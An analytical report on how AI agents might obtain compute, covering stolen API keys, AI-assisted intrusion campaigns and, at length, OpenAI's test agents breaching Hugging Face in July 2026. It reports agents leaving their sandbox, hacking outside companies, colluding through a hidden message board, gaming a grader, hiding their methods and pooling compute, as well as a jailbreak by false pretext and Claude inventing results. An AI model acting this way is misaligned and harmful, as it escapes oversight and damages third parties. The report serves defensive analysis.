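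Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) drew on cases that its security firm Mandiant had investigated at several cloud and AI providers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims were billed more than $100,000 in a single day. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) adds that some owed $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access. Palo Alto Networks also reports bills of nearly $1 million in cases where a resale service began using the stolen credentials within minutes.

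At Moonshot's API prices, $1 million from a single victim would pay for 4,000 lightly used agents for a month, which is in the lower part of the range that METR considered in 2024. This assumes that the agents could use a model as cheap as Moonshot's. The victims were often paying for closed models, which tend to cost more.

A thief can also run up charges much faster through an API than by renting machines on a hijacked account. The victim who owed $30,000 after three hours was losing $10,000 an hour. Spending that much on machines would have taken about 3,400 H100s at late-November 2026 prices. That is far more than most accounts' quotas allow, and probably more than Amazon had free when it couldn't supply eight. API providers also set limits, but these evidently didn't prevent the $30,000 bill.

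Intruders have also sent requests at higher rates. In July 2024, Sysdig recorded 61,000 requests to Amazon's AI models within three hours, or about six a second. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. The account's settings initially blocked this intruder from using the AI models, but the intruder obtained broader permissions and enabled the models. CrowdStrike, the security company that studied the case, described the two minutes as an initial burst, so the rate over a longer period may have been lower.

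Most early users of stolen access wanted it for role-play rather than attacks. Role-play accounted for about 95% of the prompts that Sysdig examined in 2024. One prompt came from a student at a Russian university, where sanctions had made legal access difficult. Such demand makes stolen access easy to sell in small amounts. David describes one reseller that offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, and Google believes the service runs on stolen keys.

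Legal action has had some effect on individual groups. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a lawsuit against a network that used customers' leaked credentials to resell access to AI services, including Microsoft's own. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a court allowed it to seize a website the network depended on. Two months later, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

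Some suspected members responded by emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. The lawsuit didn't end the trade. Cohen and Fogel found a marketplace still operating in January 2026, and Google was describing million-dollar bills that November.

### GTG-1002

Those thieves used AI mainly as something to steal and sell, but in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that used it to carry out most of an intrusion campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which would be a success rate of about one in six if "a handful" means about five.

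Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the campaign's tactical work without help. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking at a system to attacking it. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator supplied about 4% of the working time, less than the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people across the campaign. The difference may be time spent choosing targets, building the software and checking results.

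That checking was necessary because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Fabricated information is a smaller obstacle for an agent that wants compute than for a spy, because an agent that tries an invented password will find out at once that it doesn't work, while a false report about a government's plans can mislead its readers for months. The mistake would still waste time, and repeated failed logins could alert the account's owner.

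The group supplied everything an agent on its own would lack, including accounts with Anthropic, dedicated attack machines and, presumably, government money. It also got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for legitimate security companies testing their clients' defences. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent the next ten days banning the group's accounts as it identified them.

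Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so it couldn't measure what the group did with other tools. The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the speed and number of the requests.

### The September 2026 cases

A year later, smaller groups were running similar campaigns, and some no longer paid for the AI. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The attackers in the hacking cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos models.

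The clearest example of an operation running on stolen compute is GTG-50029, a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist used stolen API keys throughout the month-long campaign and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. That is about twice GTG-1002's rate, but political parties and their suppliers are probably easier targets than large technology companies. Getting inside an organisation is also only the first step towards using its computers to run a model.

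GTG-50014 consisted of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They stole AI keys from several victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In one intrusion, they went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud account in roughly three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking data from about 200 customers of a software company.

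GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, came closest to having agents supply their own compute. It broke into a test system at an AI company and stole the company's API keys, and its software automatically switched from the operation's own keys to the stolen ones. The operation then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

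The same operation used automation to open verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, and Anthropic reports that this got past the sites' identity checks. In early 2025, the models in RepliBench failed even a simple mock check. However, a person had assembled the operation's system and bought some of the services it relied on, and Anthropic gives no success rate.

The two other cases matter mainly because they show how long software could work unattended. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, used agents to register web addresses, set up servers and rebuild malicious programs whenever security software detected them. People stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two students, ran thirteen agents that collected documents on a schedule while their owners were away.

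| Case | AI accounts | Servers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | The group's own | The group's own attack machines | Presumably a government |
| GTG-50029 | Stolen keys | Servers that the activist controlled | Key owners paid for the AI; other funding unknown |
| GTG-50014 | Their own and victims' | Included ten Amazon machines that one member ran | Extortion and sales of stolen data |
| GTG-50020 | Its own, then a victim's | The operator's own systems | Extortion or sales of stolen data |
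| GTG-20006 | Not disclosed | Temporary servers that its agents set up | Presumably the Russian state |
| GTG-10007 | The group's own | The group's own | Unknown |

Of these resources, AI accounts are the ones criminals have most clearly learned to steal rather than supply themselves. The others still came mostly from people. Anthropic notes that people also kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as which targets to attack and how to make money from the results. They may have done so because they wanted control, not because the models couldn't make those decisions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no person chose the target.

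A hijacked account can also help an intruder find the next one. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud account and used its computers to run a group of AI agents. The agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. A person carried out the initial break-in and wrote the agents' instructions.

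### How long stolen compute lasts

Published reports seldom give the full lifetime of a hijacked account. The figures that exist range from minutes to weeks.

| What the intruder had | Time in use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with eight A100s (Sysdig) | 5 minutes | The intruder, for unknown reasons |
| API access that cost $30,000 (MSSP Alert) | At least 3 hours | Not reported |
| API access that cost $1 million (Google) | About 10 days if it cost $100,000 a day | Somebody cut off the access |
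| One stolen API key (GTG-50014) | About 3 weeks | Not reported; Anthropic disrupted the operation |
| Several stolen API keys (GTG-50029) | A month | Anthropic disrupted the operation |

Ten days is a rough estimate, since a victim could reach $1 million sooner at a higher daily rate. The list is also biased in both directions. It leaves out many thefts that companies stopped early, because companies are more likely to report expensive ones, and it leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet.

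The faster an intruder spends, the sooner a billing alarm goes off. Suppose a company normally spends $10,000 a month and has an alarm that goes off when it has spent $5,000 more than usual. If its billing data were always up to date, an intruder who used $100,000 of AI a day would trigger the alarm after 72 minutes. Running the eight-A100 machine would take more than six days to trigger it. A single agent using $250 of API access a month would not trigger it.

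An alarm also has to reach somebody who acts on it. The bills of $100,000 in a day show that some companies either had no effective alarm or responded slowly. A hard spending limit would work faster but also cut off the company's own programs, so many companies may be reluctant to use one.

The AI company, like the owner, can end the theft. Anthropic disrupted the operations that ran on its customers' stolen keys, and it could see what the attackers were asking Claude to do. An agent doing ordinary work through a stolen key would look less suspicious to the company. If a model ran on a hijacked GPU machine, the company would see nothing, and detection would be left to the cloud provider and the account's owner.

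These lifetimes determine how many accounts an agent would need. If each API key lasted three weeks, the agent would have to find about 17 a year to keep one working at all times. To keep a machine with eight A100s running, it would need about 57 accounts a year if the billing alarm in the example ended each theft. Each account would need a suitable quota, and the provider would need to have a machine free when the agent tried to use it.

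The agents Google described took thousands of credentials in one session, so an agent with similar abilities might find enough keys. Accounts that allow large GPU machines are rarer, and a model running on its own weights would have to copy them to a new machine each time it lost one.

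## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In the criminal cases, people chose the agents' goals. In July 2026, however, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. They were trying to pass the test rather than gain compute, but they needed other people's accounts and machines to do it. The incident therefore shows what capable agents can take from real companies with working defences, and how long they can keep it.

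### The test and the agents' aim

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a particular software vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had turned off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could download software packages through an internal service that could reach the internet.

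OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI investigating, about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board on the package service, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They hoped to learn at Hugging Face how this grader worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Some agents also tried to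 hide from the grader how they had got their answers.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting to learn about the grader or get access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. These classifications, which the investigators had little time to check, suggest that many agents had begun to collect access in case it proved useful. The shared infrastructure included ways to reach the internet and exchange files. An agent that wanted to survive would need both, as well as somewhere to run its model.

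### The timeline

The dates below are for 2026 and in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and host a small web application on Hugging Face |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic crashes the package service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
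| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | Agents take over a customer's container on Modal, a cloud provider |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's production systems |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access to a cluster, but many of them stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
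| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Agents take over a research cluster at OpenAI, which begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face system about 88 hours after they first reached the internet on 8 July. They gained administrator access less than 13 hours later.

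The agents failed far more often than they succeeded. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary of its investigation, which reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that most of these actions achieved nothing. Until 13 July, failing at Hugging Face had almost as few consequences for the agents as failing in a simulation. Hundreds of them were trying different approaches, so some could succeed even though any one attempt was unlikely to work.

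### The accounts and machines they used

The agents began with credentials that people had left on the public internet. On 10 July they found 14 that belonged to Hugging Face users and allowed the agents to upload files in those users' names. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and another as storage, and only read information from the other two.

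Some agents tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not observed any succeed. Hugging Face rejected some as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Like Claude Mythos 5, which never found a phone number, these agents did badly at signing up as new customers, but they did much better at using real customers' existing accounts.

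In May, agents in an unrelated research run had come closer to obtaining compute by using exposed credentials. They found six credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and hosted a small web application on the company's systems. It was working within four minutes, and they used it to relay requests to other websites. About 15 minutes later, they set up a second application through another user's account. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion.

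The application is a clear example of agents running their own program on someone else's computer without paying or proving who they were. But relaying web requests takes very little processing power, and the same access would not necessarily have let them run a language model. OpenAI does not report what hardware the applications used, whether the account holders owed anything, or when the applications stopped running.

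On 9 July the agents found a better base at Modal, where a customer was running a related hacking test in a container, an isolated compartment for running a program on a shared machine. According to Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, the customer had left the container open for anyone on the internet to run code in (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents gained full control of it and directed much of the later attack from there. They did not break into Modal itself, so they had only the computing resources this customer had rented.

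The agents then used previously unknown software vulnerabilities to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process datasets for its website. Several workers can share a machine, so there may have been fewer than 41 machines. OpenAI does not say whether any of the machines had a GPU, and ordinary processors can do most dataset processing of this kind.

The agents collected credentials from the workers for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and code, along with dozens of keys for outside services. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of machines managed together. In one place OpenAI describes this access as read-only, which would have let the agents view what was on the cluster but not start anything. However, they did start their own containers in two connected clusters.

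On 19 July, agents built on a different unreleased model took over a research cluster at OpenAI. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud systems and used them to create load balancers, which direct internet traffic to a company's machines. This is the incident's clearest case of agents ordering something new from a cloud provider. The load balancers gave them a way to connect machines, but no additional machines to run a model on.

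| What the agents used | How they got it | Known time in use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications on Hugging Face, in May | Exposed credentials | At least 15 minutes | Not reported |
| A customer's container on Modal | The customer had left it open | About 4 days | A lockout that Hugging Face requested |
| An account at a storage service | An exposed credential | About 4 days | Not reported; OpenAI arranged the removal of files from 20 July |
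| 41 Hugging Face workers | Software vulnerabilities | Up to 2 days | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| Hugging Face's clusters | Credentials from the workers | About 1½ days | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| A research cluster at OpenAI | Software vulnerabilities and keys that earlier agents had left | A few hours | OpenAI stopped the tests |

### No reported copies outside OpenAI

Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure describes an agent running a language model on any of these machines, copying a model's weights or buying compute, though neither states outright that none of these things happened. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how far the agents got into each company's systems. None of the seven questions they set out to answer was about compute.

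An agent would also have had little reason to move. Its model ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, and only its commands ran at Modal or Hugging Face. If OpenAI had switched off the model, the containers would have remained, but with no agent directing them.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, during the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues' analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The remaining agents still had access to Hugging Face, but there were far fewer of them. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July.

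To keep running without OpenAI, an agent would have needed another model. It could have used an open-weight model, but a large one needs GPUs, and nobody has reported finding any on the workers. It could also have used an AI company's API. The dozens of stolen keys may have included one for such an API, but OpenAI does not list the services they were for. If one of the keys was for such an API, the agents already had the main things that an API-based agent needs.

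The agents started containers at Hugging Face, which is also evidence that they could have installed such a program. But starting a container is easier than keeping an agent working in it for months, and older models did worst at that kind of lasting setup in RepliBench.

### A foothold that outlasted its makers

Hugging Face removed the intruders from its clusters, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It has not reported finding the agents there again, so the published evidence suggests that they kept no lasting access.

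By 13 July, agents at OpenAI had stolen the key that the package service used to issue administrator credentials, and had left copies of it where other agents could read them. On 19 July, agents from a separate test, using a different model, found the copies and used them to regain administrator access. No single agent had to stay running or keep its own program hidden, because later agents could use what earlier ones had left.

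This matters for estimates of how long an agent could keep stolen compute. If an agent stores working credentials somewhere that outlasts its machine, another copy can quickly regain access, unless the owner has revoked them. However, the July agents relied on OpenAI to keep launching more agents, which a rogue population would have to do for itself.

Cleaning up took OpenAI some time, even though it owned everything involved. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff shut down six containers that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas on the package service that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, they believed they had shut down every job that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version of the model in light use. Although this was not a rogue copy, it shows how a company can lose track of where its models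 are running.

### The barriers that failed and those that held

The agents paid for nothing outside OpenAI. The exposed credentials were for accounts that their owners had already set up, and Modal's customer had already rented the container. Quotas and the GPU shortage hardly affected the agents, because most of the machines were already running. An agent trying to get eight H200s would still have faced quotas and the shortage, even with a stolen cloud credential.

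Security failed at several points. Installing updates promptly would not have been enough to prevent the intrusion, because the agents found vulnerabilities that the software's makers did not know about. Palisade's self-copying test did not establish whether agents could break into a defended company. OpenAI's agents did break into one, though they used a stronger model than the agents in Palisade's test, and hundreds of them attacked.

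Refusals worked better than the outcome suggests, since each one stopped an attempt. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had obtained a worker's credentials asked for a wider list of the cluster's contents and its stored secrets, and the system denied both requests. Other agents asked the owners of private datasets for access, and only a few got it. One agent gained access to Hugging Face's code and proposed a change, but the company never merged it. After a refusal, the agents looked for a different approach, often with a credential that another agent had found.

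Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several signals and flagged it. The last action that the company recovered came at most 46 hours after the agents' first command on a worker. The ten-day median that Palisade cited is about five times as long.

The comparison makes Hugging Face look somewhat better than it should, because these agents produced a great many signals. A single agent trying to use a small part of one server unnoticed would have produced far fewer. On the other hand, the attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests it could have responded sooner.

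Revoking the credentials and locking the agents out ended their access to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that took the errors for a temporary overload and decided to wait, and another that posted a notice that its credential no longer worked. But the main coordinators had stopped running more than a day before the lockout, so it is uncertain whether it would have worked as well against all 700 agents.

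Detection was much slower at OpenAI. An internal team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the alert of 27 June had led staff to the test itself, but it kept running because the on-call staff did not think they needed to stop it. OpenAI concedes that earlier signs could have triggered a quicker response.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned about its agents' role only a week after the breach. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had come across in its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them during the attack.

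The agents gained much deeper access after OpenAI had detected them. The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and started containers in the research cluster.

### What OpenAI supplied

The agents had advantages that an agent on its own would lack. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, trained one of the models to keep going, and paid for all their inference.

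In follow-up tests of the safeguards, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that its customers' versions use. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could then fall more than a hundredfold. These experiments were preliminary, and they provide little evidence about an open-weight model run by someone who wants it to spread, since that person would leave out any instructions against it.

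Persistence mattered most on the 198 of 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever completed, some of which may have no solution. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

A rogue agent might not behave this way. It might be able to reach its goal by ordinary means, or it might give up sooner. But there are few legitimate ways to get a GPU machine without money or an identity, so a model that has learned never to stop could respond to that task much as these agents responded to an impossible test.

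OpenAI has not published what the agents' work cost, but it was probably expensive. If each of the 700 attackers used as many tokens as a lightly used agent does in a month, which would cost $250 at Moonshot's prices, the total would have been $175,000. At the same rate, 20,000 agents, a low reading of the "tens of thousands" that OpenAI launched, would have cost $5 million. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of API credits just to analyse what had happened.

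Agents that tried to earn money in 2026 made far too little to pay for an attack like this. A thief might be able to run one with a hijacked AI account, but 700 agents using one stolen key would be conspicuous, and losing the key would stop all of them.

The agents also found a way to use more of OpenAI's compute than any one of them was allowed for its task. When the agent that had started the message board was running low on compute, it passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much higher limit. The second agent went on to direct hundreds of others, and persuaded some that had little compute left to use it on risky experiments for the group.

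This was a kind of gain in compute, since an agent that recruits a hundred others can use their allowances for its own project, but it did not increase the total compute OpenAI was paying for. Still, for an agent inside an AI company, recruiting other agents may be easier than obtaining a machine, and it requires no payment or identity check.

The agents' motives may also have limited what they did. They were looking for information about a grader, so they had no reason to search Hugging Face for idle GPUs. Forlini reports that whenever they tried a destructive command on the company's cloud account, they asked the system only to simulate it. One agent that could have restarted or deleted machines chose not to on ethical grounds, although it continued the intrusion. Agents that wanted compute might have taken more of it, and would probably have disrupted more of Hugging Face's own work in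 doing so.

### Changes at both companies

Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities that the agents had used to get in, tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters, and began replacing other credentials as a precaution. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked much of the work. They instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run themselves, and advised other companies to have such a model ready.

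Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the US law against computer hacking.

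OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the agents had worked. It now runs risky code in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls. It also locked away the research model's weights, stopped using the model, and paused some training of its newest models. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In future training, OpenAI plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

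The most important change for detection is an AI monitor that now reads the reasoning and actions of capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI calculates that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

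Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show that the alert is false. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the first alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule also addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff let the test continue after a genuine alert. But OpenAI can pause only the models it runs. If an agent ran on somebody else's hardware, companies in Hugging Face's position would have to defend themselves.
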